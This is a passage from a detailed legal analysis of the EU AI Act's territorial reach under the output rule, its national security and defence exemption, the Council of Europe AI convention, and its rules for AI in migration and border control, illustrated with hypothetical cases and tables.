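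A company can come under the Act and still have very few duties. The design company is an example, since a logo is not a deepfake. The literal reading would impose a much heavier burden for a hiring or credit system, because all the high-risk duties would apply.

The Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals cannot directly create rights or duties, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out. The Court also does not let a recital override the clear wording of an article. Both principles favour the literal reading. But "used in the Union" is not very clear, and courts regularly consult recitals to interpret vague phrases. The drafting history could support either side. Parliament had put the requirement of intention in the article itself, and it ended up in the recital during the final negotiations, according to Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute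 of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*. The negotiators may have wanted to drop the requirement, or they may have thought it was enough to keep it as guidance.

The Court's competition cases offer a better argument for requiring at least some foresight. In *Intel* the Court accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct when it was foreseeable that the conduct would have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The British design company could not foresee a French office, and one logo has no substantial effect. Since the Court checks that international law allows the scope it gives to an EU rule, it has a reason to use the recital to exclude such cases. Some practitioners already write as if it had done so, and Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* includes the word "intended" in its statement of the output rule. A foreign company that relied on this reading would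 be taking a risk until the Court decides.

### Where someone uses an output

A company's intention does not determine where an AI system's output is used. If a system at a company's head office in Toronto rejects an applicant for a job in Vienna, the company may have used the output in Canada, where it made the decision, or in Austria, where the decision took effect.

On one reading, any effect on a person in the EU is enough for the AI Act to apply. Yusifli comes close to this reading by treating a foreign employer's use of AI "on EU workers" as use in the EU. The reading fits Recital 22's aim of protecting people in the EU, and it's easy to apply because a regulator only has to find out where the affected person is. It would also prevent companies from avoiding the Act by moving their decisions abroad.

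Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at the University of Marburg, calls this answer intuitive but thinks it is wrong in most cases. Bartylla distinguishes two situations. In the first, **AI outsourcing**, someone in the EU gets results from a company abroad that runs the system, as the Dublin insurer does. Bartylla decides such cases by imagining that the foreign company had supplied the recipient with the system instead of its results. If that would have counted as placing a system on the EU market, the recipient uses the output in the EU.

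In **AI offshoring**, the company that wants the output runs the system itself, in a third country. The Toronto head office is an example. Bartylla proposes a test with three steps, each of which applies only if the previous ones do not:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, the output is used only where that environment is.
2. If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only if the activity falls within that law's territorial scope.
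3. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is. These include systems that have only transparency duties and systems used in arbitration.

The step that defers to other EU laws matters most because it covers most high-risk uses. Banking rules apply to credit decisions, anti-discrimination law to hiring, and the GDPR to almost anything that involves personal data. Bartylla argues that the legislators set the territorial limits of these laws carefully. For example, EU banking law does not apply to a foreign bank when the customer approached it on their own initiative. Suppose a Frenchwoman asks a bank in Singapore for a loan, unprompted, and the bank scores her with AI. EU banking law would not cover the loan, but under the effects reading the AI Act would still cover the scoring system. Bartylla sees no evidence that the legislators wanted to disturb the existing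 limits in this way. Companies also already know the older rules, so the result is easier to foresee.

A weakness of this argument is that the legislators knew Article 3 of the GDPR well when they drafted the AI Act and could have copied its tests of targeting and monitoring. They chose different words, which may mean that they wanted a different scope. Hickman and Harper assume this when they contrast the "reasonably tightly focused" GDPR with the AI Act.

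Bartylla gives intention only a small role. Providers generally don't care what happens to the output, so the intention has to be that of the deployer or a private user, and knowing that they are using the output in the EU should be enough. This would protect the British design company, which didn't know the output was being used there.

Providers have a separate defence under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any limit on a fundamental right to be proportionate. The output rule can make a provider abroad responsible because of something a customer did, and it puts most of the burden on the provider. Bartylla concludes that the rule goes too far if a provider has done everything reasonable to prevent use of its outputs in the EU, for instance by building warnings into the system. It will be hard to decide how much is reasonable. If a line in the terms of service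 were enough, foreign providers would add one and go on serving companies that work for European clients. A provider that knows its customers send outputs to the EU should have to do more, such as refusing service for that purpose.

### Affected persons in point (g)

Point (g) applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". This probably doesn't settle the matter in favour of the effects reading, even though a rejected applicant in Vienna is plainly such a person.

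Parliament introduced point (g) as Amendment 149. Its version covered people in the EU only if someone had placed the system on the market or put it into service there, so it added no new link to the EU. The final text dropped that condition, but Bartylla finds no evidence that the policy changed. Unlike points (a) and (c), point (g) does not expressly mention providers in third countries. The output rule would also be nearly redundant if the Act applied to every company responsible for a system that affects someone in the EU. Point (g) is therefore better read as identifying people who can rely on the Act when another point already makes it apply to a company. However, a court that wanted to protect people in the EU more widely could give weight to the removal of the condition.

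Yusifli concludes from point (g) that the Act contains no provisions directly about systems used to manage workers outside the EU. However, Article 85 allows any person with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the supervising authority, and Article 86 allows "any affected person" to ask a deployer to explain certain decisions. Yusifli thinks that workers abroad might benefit from both articles if their employer has a presence in the EU. The Moroccan warehouse workers have a fair argument that they qualify. Their Belgian employer is a deployer in the EU and has to arrange human oversight of a high-risk system anyway, so letting the workers complain adds no new duty. The right to an explanation is less certain, because an employer could argue that point (g) limits "affected persons" throughout the Act to those in the EU.

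### Four cases under both readings

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes a credit score that a company produces in Lagos and a European lender relies on. Suppose the lender is in Lisbon and the borrower in Porto. On Bartylla's test, the Act applies to the Lagos company because the lender is outsourcing the scoring, and supplying the scoring system to the lender would have placed it on the EU market. The Act also applies on the effects reading, because the score affects a borrower in Portugal. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use, so the company would have to meet the high-risk duties once they start to apply.

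The results change if the Lisbon lender uses the same service for a borrower in Luanda. Bartylla's outsourcing test depends on who receives the output, so the Act still applies. If the only test were an effect on someone in the EU, the Act would not apply, and the supposedly broader reading would be narrower in this case. Its supporters would do better to say that either an effect or a recipient in the EU is enough.

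In the second case, the Toronto head office uses AI to rank applicants for the job in Vienna. If a manager in Vienna chooses from the ranking, the company uses the output in the EU on any reading. If the head office decides alone, Bartylla's test leads to EU anti-discrimination law, which covers hiring for jobs in the EU, so the Act should apply to the whole ranking, including an applicant who lives in Belgrade. On the effects reading, the Act applies because some applicants live in the EU, and not because of the applicant in Belgrade.

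If someone living in Vienna applies for a job in Toronto, the effects reading covers this case too. Anti-discrimination law probably does not, so the Act would not apply on Bartylla's test. But if the company also tracks what applicants do online, the GDPR's monitoring rule may cover the processing. Two EU laws then lead to different answers for the same hiring decision, and Bartylla's test has no rule for choosing between them.

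A dating app run from a third country raises the most urgent of the four questions, because it may involve a practice that the Act already bans. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list among these practices the use of biometric data to infer characteristics such as a person's race or sexual orientation. Suppose the app does this with users' photographs to match them. On the effects reading, the ban applies if the app has even one user in the EU. Under Bartylla's test, the ban applies if the GDPR covers the app, which it does if the app advertises in Germany and takes payment in euros.

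A harder case is an app that serves only Brazil but has a few users on holiday in Lisbon. The app does not target people in the EU, so the GDPR's targeting rule would not cover it. But matching users by analysing what they do in the app may count as monitoring their behaviour, which would bring the app under the GDPR while they are in Lisbon. The two readings would then lead to the same result. The company might also be covered without the output rule, because point (a) applies directly if the app itself is an AI system and the company offers it to people in the EU.

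In the last case, a data centre in Switzerland uses AI to control its cooling, and a Polish hospital keeps its records there. Such a system can be high-risk as part of critical digital infrastructure. Under the effects reading, the Act applies because a cooling failure may harm patients in Poland. Under Bartylla's test, it does not apply, because the system's output is an instruction to cooling equipment in Switzerland. The wording of the Act supports Bartylla's test here, since it would be odd to say that anybody in Poland "uses" a command to a Swiss fan. The effects reading could also extend the Act to foreign power stations and phone networks that people in the EU depend on. Under Bartylla's test, however, the hospital has to rely on its contract or some other law for protection.

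### What Commission guidance settles

The European Commission has issued several sets of guidelines on the Act, but none is devoted to the output rule, and its FAQ has no entry on the rule. The Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

The existing guidance helps more with point (a), particularly on when a provider has placed a model on the market, than with point (c). Pistillo reports that the guidelines on banned practices interpret "use" broadly, to cover using a system at any time after its provider has placed it on the market or put it into service. But the output rule depends on the use of the system's output, rather than the use of the system itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help a company decide whether its system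 is high-risk, which matters only once it knows that the Act applies.

In October 2026 Okoro and Radeljić still listed the meaning of "used" among the open questions, and recommended that the AI Office write guidance for organisations in third countries. Some of that guidance may come indirectly, since the plans described in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* include guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, and joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the Act fits with data protection law. If the joint guidelines tie the output rule to Article 3 of the GDPR, regulators will have adopted much of Bartylla's approach. For now, a company in Lagos that sells scores to a lender in Lisbon should assume that the Act covers it. It is unclear whether the Act also covers a company in Toronto that rejects an applicant from Vienna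 for a Canadian job.

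## The exemption for national security, defence and the military

Article 2(3) exempts military, defence and national security uses from the whole AI Act, including its bans, even when a system has one of the links to the EU listed in Article 2(1). For example, the Act largely forbids the police to use live face recognition to identify passers-by in public places. An intelligence service that does the same in a railway station to catch a spy does not breach the Act, though it may breach national law or human rights.

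The AI Omnibus did not change the exemption, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The exemption has three clauses, each with a different function.

The exemption begins with the competence clause, which protects the powers of member states. The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it must not affect member states' competences in national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. If Denmark hired a private company to analyse intercepted messages for its intelligence service, the clause would still apply. Foreign governments can't rely on the clause because it reflects Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. In *Schrems II*, a 2020 case about data transfers to the United States, the Court of Justice held that Article 4(2) concerns only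 EU members.

The exclusive-purpose clause exempts an AI system from the Act to the extent that someone markets it, supplies it for first use or uses it only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether that is a public authority or a private company. The clause does not specify whose defence or security it means, so it probably also covers systems used by a foreign army with a base in the EU.

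An early version of the exemption, which Slovenia proposed when it chaired the Council, left some of this open. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the Act would cover a company that developed a system on its own initiative to sell to armies. Under the final wording it does not, provided that the company markets the system only for military use. ECNL also asked about military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. This is probably exempt too, since the final text refers to defence in general and the EU Treaty's chapter on defence policy includes peacekeeping missions.

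Under the foreign-output clause, the Act does not apply to a system that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU if people there use its output exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The clause is an exception to the output rule. Suppose a company in Colorado runs AI on satellite images and sends the Polish defence ministry a weekly count of vehicles at foreign bases. The output rule alone would bring the company under the Act, as a deployer abroad whose output someone uses in the EU. The exclusive-purpose clause might not exempt it, because it uses the same system to estimate harvests for American grain traders. That work does not affect the foreign-output exemption, which depends only on how the output is used in the EU.

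The company's position is less certain if it also sells harvest estimates to a French insurer. The exclusive-purpose clause contains the words "in so far", which let a lawyer separate exempt uses of a system from the others, but the foreign-output clause lacks them. On a strict reading, one civilian customer in the EU would bring the whole system under the Act, including the reports to the Polish ministry. The legislators are unlikely to have intended that, and a court would probably consider each use separately. Harvest estimates carry almost no duties, but a foreign company that identifies people in photographs for both an EU army and an EU police force has more reason to worry.

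The exclusive-purpose and foreign-output clauses mention only AI systems, not general-purpose models. An army's use of a commercial chatbot is exempt, but the developer still has duties for the underlying model because it has placed the model on the EU market. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a developer supplies only to defence ministries.

### Systems with more than one purpose

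Armies and police forces often buy similar software, sometimes from the same company. The legislators dealt with this in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which covers three situations:

- A provider markets a system for an exempt purpose and also for another one, such as policing. The Act covers the system, and the provider should make it comply. An army or intelligence service can still use it, and that use is exempt.
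- Someone takes a military or intelligence system and uses it for another purpose, such as policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. The Act then covers the system, and whoever uses it in the new way should ensure that it complies.
- An army or intelligence service uses a system that a provider marketed for civilian or police work. The Act does not cover that use.

The rule on repurposed systems is the weakest of these in practice. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that a military system would often become high-risk when police or prisons started to use it, and would then have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They ask what guarantees compliance and what happens if nobody complies. A police force that borrows an army's software during a riot probably has neither the technical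 documentation nor the time to check the system. The recital can't create a duty by itself, so the force's obligations depend on how the Act's ordinary definitions of provider and deployer apply to a borrowed system.

### One system and three customers

Suppose a contractor in Lille makes a system that finds particular people in video by their faces and follows them from camera to camera. The contractor sells it to the French domestic intelligence service, a Belgian police force and the Canadian army. This kind of face recognition is a listed high-risk use, so the duties in the table include the high-risk ones once those start to apply.

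| Use | Customer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian police search recorded video for a robbery suspect | Covered as a deployer | Covered as the provider |
| French intelligence service follows a suspected spy | Exempt | Covered, because it markets the same system for policing |
| French service uses a version that the contractor makes only for intelligence work | Exempt | Exempt for that version |
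| French service lends that version to city police for a football match | Police covered | Doubtful, because it never marketed that version for policing |
| Canadian army uses the system in Canada | Not covered, because there is no link to the EU | Not covered for that sale, though it may need an export licence |
| Canadian army uses the system at its base in Latvia | Exempt, although the army is a deployer located in the EU | Exempt for that sale |

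The exemption therefore benefits the intelligence service more than the contractor. The service may receive a product that meets every high-risk requirement, with logs and controls for human oversight, but the Act does not require the service to use them.

Suppose the Canadian army uses an AI system in Canada to analyse video and sends the results to the Latvian army, which passes some of them to police investigating smugglers. The police use is not military, so the output rule may cover the Canadian army as a deployer abroad. The Canadian army could still be exempt under Article 2(4) if it was acting under an agreement on law enforcement cooperation with adequate safeguards.

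The table relies on a distinction between policing and national security, which is hardest to draw in counter-terrorism. If the Belgian police use the system to watch a suspected terrorist cell, they may be doing both. The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, so the police would normally remain covered. But the exemption applies regardless of the type of entity, so a government could argue that the police were protecting national security.

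### The 2020 judgments

The Court of Justice had already dealt with governments that relied on national security to argue that EU law did not apply, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both decided on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let a state authority order telecoms companies to pass data about everyone's communications, such as their time, location and recipients, to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that, among other things, required companies to keep such data in bulk. Thirteen states intervened to support the governments, according to *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment on British mass surveillance.

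The Court rejected the governments' argument that Article 4(2) left national security entirely to them. It held that a state can't make EU law inapplicable merely by acting for the sake of national security. The law at issue, the ePrivacy Directive, regulates how telecoms companies process communications data. The Court reasoned that companies are processing data even when they store it or hand it over on a government's orders, so the directive applies. The directive also lets states restrict its rights for national security reasons, which would make little sense if such restrictions fell outside it.

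The governments therefore had to respect EU fundamental rights. The Court ruled out the blanket handover of data to the agencies. It allowed blanket retention for a limited time if a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. But it accepted that the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern that interception.

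Article 2(3) of the AI Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it removes the distinction between a state that acts alone and one that acts through companies. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that this may contradict the case law of the EU Court of Justice. On this argument, the case law is part of EU primary law and ranks with the treaties, so it overrides the AI Act. The legislative history supports the suspicion that governments wanted to get around the Court's judgments. In 2021 the Council put a similar exemption into a draft ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, a group of states led by France then insisted on the exemption in the AI Act.

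The member states' case for the exemption begins with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security their sole responsibility. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules. It describes public international law as the more suitable framework for military systems, particularly where armies use lethal force. The argument about national rules is stronger in some countries than in others. Constantino and van der Linden describe a Dutch statute of 2017 that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act would. They doubt that every member state has comparable safeguards, and some have a record of questionable intelligence practices.

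*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) also contains an argument for the states. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the EU had held that EU data protection law did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to authorities in a third country, because the transfers served public security, even though private companies made them. In 2020 the Court declined to apply that ruling to the ePrivacy Directive, because the older law had excluded security-related processing in general, whoever carried it out, while the Directive required a distinction between states and companies. The AI Act's exemption, like the older law's, applies whoever carries out the activity, and its wording is more explicit.

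The judgments show that Article 4(2) does not by itself keep EU law out of national security, but not that the EU must regulate everything it may regulate. Constantino and van der Linden conclude only that the Treaty did not *require* the legislators to exempt security systems. The legislators could have covered the contractor in Lille when it sells only to intelligence services, but chose not to. A challenge to the whole exemption would therefore probably fail. A challenge to a government's claim that a particular use serves national security has a better chance, because the Court interprets exceptions to EU law strictly and expects governments to justify them.

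### Where national security ends

Such a challenge would depend on how *La Quadrature du Net* defined national security. The Court linked it to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Public security has a very similar definition in EU law but stays within the EU's reach. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, whereas the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime belongs to public security.

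On this test, the Belgian police might be protecting national security when they use cameras to watch a cell that is planning an attack. They would be protecting public security when they run the same cameras every day in case someone plans one. The test suits a measure that starts and ends with a threat better than it suits a product, as Vogiatzoglou points out, because a company putting a system on the market can't know how serious or immediate the threats will be when customers use it.

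Vogiatzoglou expects the exemption to matter less in practice than its wording suggests. Many intelligence services depend on commercial suppliers. To escape the Act, those suppliers would need a separate version of their product for intelligence services, which may not be profitable. The argument is persuasive for products, but an intelligence service that uses a compliant product is still exempt from a deployer's duties.

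Data protection law fills part of the gap. The 2020 case law limits that law's national security exception, so a telecoms company required to run an algorithm on its customers' data for an intelligence service must still comply with EU data protection law. Some scholars argue that EU law also applies when an agency analyses data that came from companies or the police. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls this reading debatable and gives two examples. An intelligence service might buy data-mining software like Palantir's and run it itself, or use Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives complete access to a target's phone. The state does not need to order a telecoms company to do anything in either case, so the reasoning in the 2020 cases does not clearly apply.

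### Known uses and secret ones

Nobody outside government can say how often states rely on Article 2(3). The Act imposes no duty to register or report an exempt system, and states often classify such projects, according to Prabu and Wisniak's *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026). The public record consists mostly of laws, court cases and refused requests for information.

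France is the best-documented example. A 2015 law allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms over large sets of communications data to find possible terrorists, and the authorities later extended the monitoring to websites, messaging apps and web searches. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. The legal basis and general aims are public, but Prabu and Wisniak describe the precise scope and safeguards as opaque. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether each algorithm would count as an AI system under the Act. The French programme was at issue in *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court allowed automated analysis of everyone's data only during a serious threat to national security, and only if a court or independent body could review the decision.

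Governments have also invoked national security in matters unrelated to intelligence work. Spain cited it when refusing to give the civil society group Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio had asked for access in 2018, and in 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected the government's argument and ordered it to comply. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason when it refused to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services. Neither case involved Article 2(3), so they are evidence of how governments invoke national security in general, not of how they use the exemption.

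In February 2026, Prabu and Wisniak wrote about the Hungarian government's use of face recognition against people at banned Pride events. They think the practice may breach the Act's ban on live identification in public. The government had not invoked national security by then, but they worry that it could invoke the exemption later. That claim would be weak under the Court's definition, since a Pride march does not threaten to destabilise the state.

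### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in May 2024. Countries outside Europe helped to negotiate it and can join. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whatever type of entity carries them out.

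The convention's "related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", but the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) narrows the difference by applying the exception only as far as an activity concerns national security. The convention still covers dual-use systems when a party intends them for other purposes. It also covers ordinary policing, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. The contractor's three customers would therefore get much the same results as under the AI Act. According to Constantino and van der Linden, an earlier draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, and the negotiators dropped that word.

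Unlike Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the convention also requires exempt activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights treaties, and to respect democratic institutions. This adds little to states' existing obligations. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, and a government that interferes with privacy or free expression on that ground must show that its measure has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, criticise the AI convention for replacing this case-by-case test with a blanket exemption. They report that the European Commission had lobbied for an exclusion like the one in the AI Act.

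The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence completely, without the condition it attaches to the national security exemption. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council's statute, which leaves defence to the member states. Babická and Giacomin object that the European Convention on Human Rights clearly applies to defence, since it contains rules on which rights a state may suspend in wartime.

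The AI convention does not bind anyone yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. The convention would take effect at least three months after the last required ratification, so one in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

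When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The contractor in Lille would therefore keep the Article 2(3) exemption for the version it sells only to intelligence services. Norway, by contrast, has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies.

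## AI in migration and border control

The AI Act classifies AI used in migration and border control as high-risk and contains no general exemption for it, although many descriptions suggest that it does. *AI at the Borders* (Ibsais, 2025), for instance, criticises an "exemption for border control" while also noting the high-risk classification. A foreign ministry that scores visa applicants has to meet most of the same duties as a bank that scores borrowers, starting in December 2027 for new systems.

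The EU AI Act loosens three duties for migration and border control. Authorities register their systems out of public view, they can sometimes skip a second human check of a biometric match, and AI components of the EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. Article 2(4) also exempts some foreign authorities and international organisations. A government can try to invoke the national security exemption in Article 2(3), but an ordinary visa decision is not a national security matter merely because it concerns a foreigner.

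### The four listed uses

Point 7 of the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) covers systems that public authorities or EU bodies use, or that others use on their behalf, for four purposes:

- as polygraphs (lie detectors) or similar tools;
- to assess a risk, such as a security risk, a health risk or a risk of irregular migration, posed by someone who has entered a member state or intends to;
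- to help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence;
- to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control, except when verifying travel documents.

Most visa applicants, and most people who intend to enter a member state, are still abroad. The legislators therefore expected the high-risk duties to cover decisions about people outside the EU, even though Article 2(1)(g) mentions only affected persons who are in the EU.

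Lie detectors are the most disputed entry. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, looked for signs of deception in travellers' faces, and researchers tried a similar system, AVATAR, at Bucharest airport. Ibsais objects that such tools lack scientific validity and produce many false positives. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, so border authorities may use it if they meet the duties for high-risk systems. The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula argues for a complete ban in *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), because people express emotions differently across cultures and a face does not reliably show what someone feels.

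The high-risk duties could achieve part of what a ban would. Providers must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, which would be hard for a lie detector if the critics are right about the science. But providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Vavoula counts this as a failing of the migration rules, though the same procedure applies to hiring and credit systems. Under Recital 63, a high-risk listing does not make a use lawful under other laws, so data protection law may still forbid a lie detector that passes its assessment.

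The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU scheduled to launch in the last quarter of 2026, will assess risk on the largest scale. Travellers who need no visa, such as Britons and Brazilians, will have to apply online before they leave. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases and with risk indicators, which combine details such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If there is no match, the system will issue the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check it and officials in a member state will decide. They may not refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator.

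It is unclear whether ETIAS is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a program that compares an application with a fixed list arguably infers nothing. A machine-learning tool that chose the indicators would fit the definition better. If ETIAS falls outside the definition, the high-risk duties will not apply to it even after 2030.

Germany uses dialect recognition software in asylum procedures, which can affect whether an applicant's account of their origin is considered reliable. The civil liberties group Statewatch examines automated dialect recognition at the EU Asylum Agency and Frontex's use of AI at sea. Vavoula counts border surveillance towers and the tracking of ships through their radio signals as systems that detect people. The towers fit this description well, but a supplier could argue that a program that follows radio signals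 detects ships rather than people, which could take some maritime surveillance out of the high-risk category.

### What the list leaves out

Point 7 excludes checks of travel documents, so a gate that tests whether a passport is genuine is not high-risk on that ground. The gate may also compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph. This is biometric verification, which checks only whether someone is the person they claim to be, and the Act regulates it less strictly than a search for a face among thousands. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began replacing passport stamps in October 2025, uses both methods. It searches its records when visitors first register their faces and fingerprints, and can verify their identity on later trips.

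The final list also omits AI that predicts trends in migration and border crossings, which the European Parliament wanted to include. Some duties, such as telling the affected person that an authority is using AI, would make little sense for a model that predicts how many boats will leave Libya next month, because it singles out no individual. Others would still make sense, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires an authority to identify the groups that a system is likely to affect. Vavoula points out that forecasts can help a country prepare beds and staff, but can also help it stop people before they reach the border and ask for asylum.

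Systems that play a minor role in a decision can also fall outside the high-risk category. Recital 53 gives examples such as sorting incoming documents, finding duplicate applications and translating initial documents. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify for this exemption, and Vavoula expects them to treat most AI in this field as not high-risk. However, a system that profiles people cannot qualify, which should keep most tools for scoring applicants in the high-risk category. Vavoula's prediction is therefore more plausible for software that handles files.

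EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, a statement by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of digital rights and migrants' rights groups, wrongly claims that the high-risk list excludes biometric identification, which point 7 expressly includes. The coalition is right that the list excludes forecasting tools and fingerprint scanners that only verify a traveller's identity.

Its argument that the Act's bans give migrants little protection is stronger. The ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement, and Recital 19 excludes border control areas from the definition of public places. Border guards may therefore scan faces in a passport queue, subject to the high-risk duties and data protection law. Elsewhere, police can use exceptions to the ban to find trafficking victims, prevent threats to life or look for suspects of certain serious crimes. Vavoula worries that they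 could stretch these exceptions to scan migrants in general, since many countries treat breaches of immigration law as crimes and people in unsafe boats are in danger. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve such use beforehand, which makes routine scanning harder to justify.

### Registration out of public view

Providers of high-risk systems in the listed areas, and public authorities that use them, normally have to enter them in an EU database that anyone can read. Article 49(4) puts entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and national supervisory authorities can read. These entries also contain less information, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

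| Information | Most other listed systems | Migration and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and purpose | Public | Supervisors only |
| Name of the public authority using it | Public | Supervisors only |
| Data it uses and its basic logic | Public | Not in the database |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not in the database |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Public | Not in the database |

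EDRi concludes that affected people, civil society groups and journalists will be unable to find out where authorities use such systems. Statewatch calls the secrecy a "silicon curtain". The authorities must still carry out the impact assessment and send the results to their supervisor. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. That duty has an exception for law enforcement but none for migration, so a visa applicant should be told that AI was used, even though a journalist can't look up the system.

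Authorities defend secrecy by arguing that publicity helps people evade controls. This justifies hiding camera positions or alert thresholds, but the public database requires neither. An entry stating that a ministry scores visa applications with a particular product would give a smuggler little help, but a lawyer with several refused clients could use it to look for a pattern in the refusals. The argument is stronger for covert surveillance, where revealing that a system exists may defeat its purpose. The legislators could have limited secrecy to such cases, but they applied it to the whole field. A government can still publish more than the EU database does. The Netherlands, for example, has run a public register of government algorithms since 2022.

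The AI Omnibus shortened an annex on which Article 49(4) depends, though it did not amend the article. A provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but under the Omnibus the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons or the member states where the system is available. Migration entries never included the reasons, but they did include the member states. Supervisors can no longer learn from a migration entry where the system is available, and they must still ask the provider for its reasons.

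### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as facial images with a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

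The exception removes the second check, but at least one trained person must still be able to understand, question and override the system. It also depends on EU or national law, so a border force cannot waive the check just because it is busy. The exception might be justified at a remote border post with one officer on duty at night. But Vavoula objects that the Act does not explain what is special about these fields or when a second check is disproportionate, although a false match can lead to detention, a refusal of protection or return to another country. Skipping a check that takes a few minutes is hard to justify when the consequences are this serious.

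Even without its exception, the two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the AI Act is narrow, because it covers only "remote" biometric identification. Asylum seekers who give their fingerprints for Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, take an active part, so the search is probably not remote and one person may confirm the match. Such searches are likely to become more common, because Eurodac rules that apply from June 2026 add facial images and lower the minimum age for collecting biometric data from fourteen to six. The Omnibus did not change Article 14(5).

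### The large databases until 2030

Article 111(1) covers AI components of six databases and the software that links them. The databases are ETIAS, Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System, the Schengen Information System (alerts on people and objects that police and border guards are looking for), the Visa Information System, and a system that shows which member states hold criminal records on non-EU nationals. Components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act, but its bans apply in the meantime.

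The EU is still connecting these databases, and Vavoula finds some delay understandable for that reason. The Omnibus left Article 111(1) alone but postponed the high-risk rules around it, and the dates now fit together oddly:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Database component in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Database component that enters service between 2 August and 2 December 2027 | Probably 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
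| A ministry's own visa tool in service before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Any of these that enters service from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

If neither system changes, the databases therefore have only five months longer to comply than a ministry's own tool. The gap can be larger after a redesign, because a ministry that substantially redesigns its tool in 2028 has to comply then, while Article 111(1), which covers the databases, contains no such condition. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, could replace a matching algorithm in 2028 and argue that it still had until the end of 2030, unless the change was so great that it created a new system.

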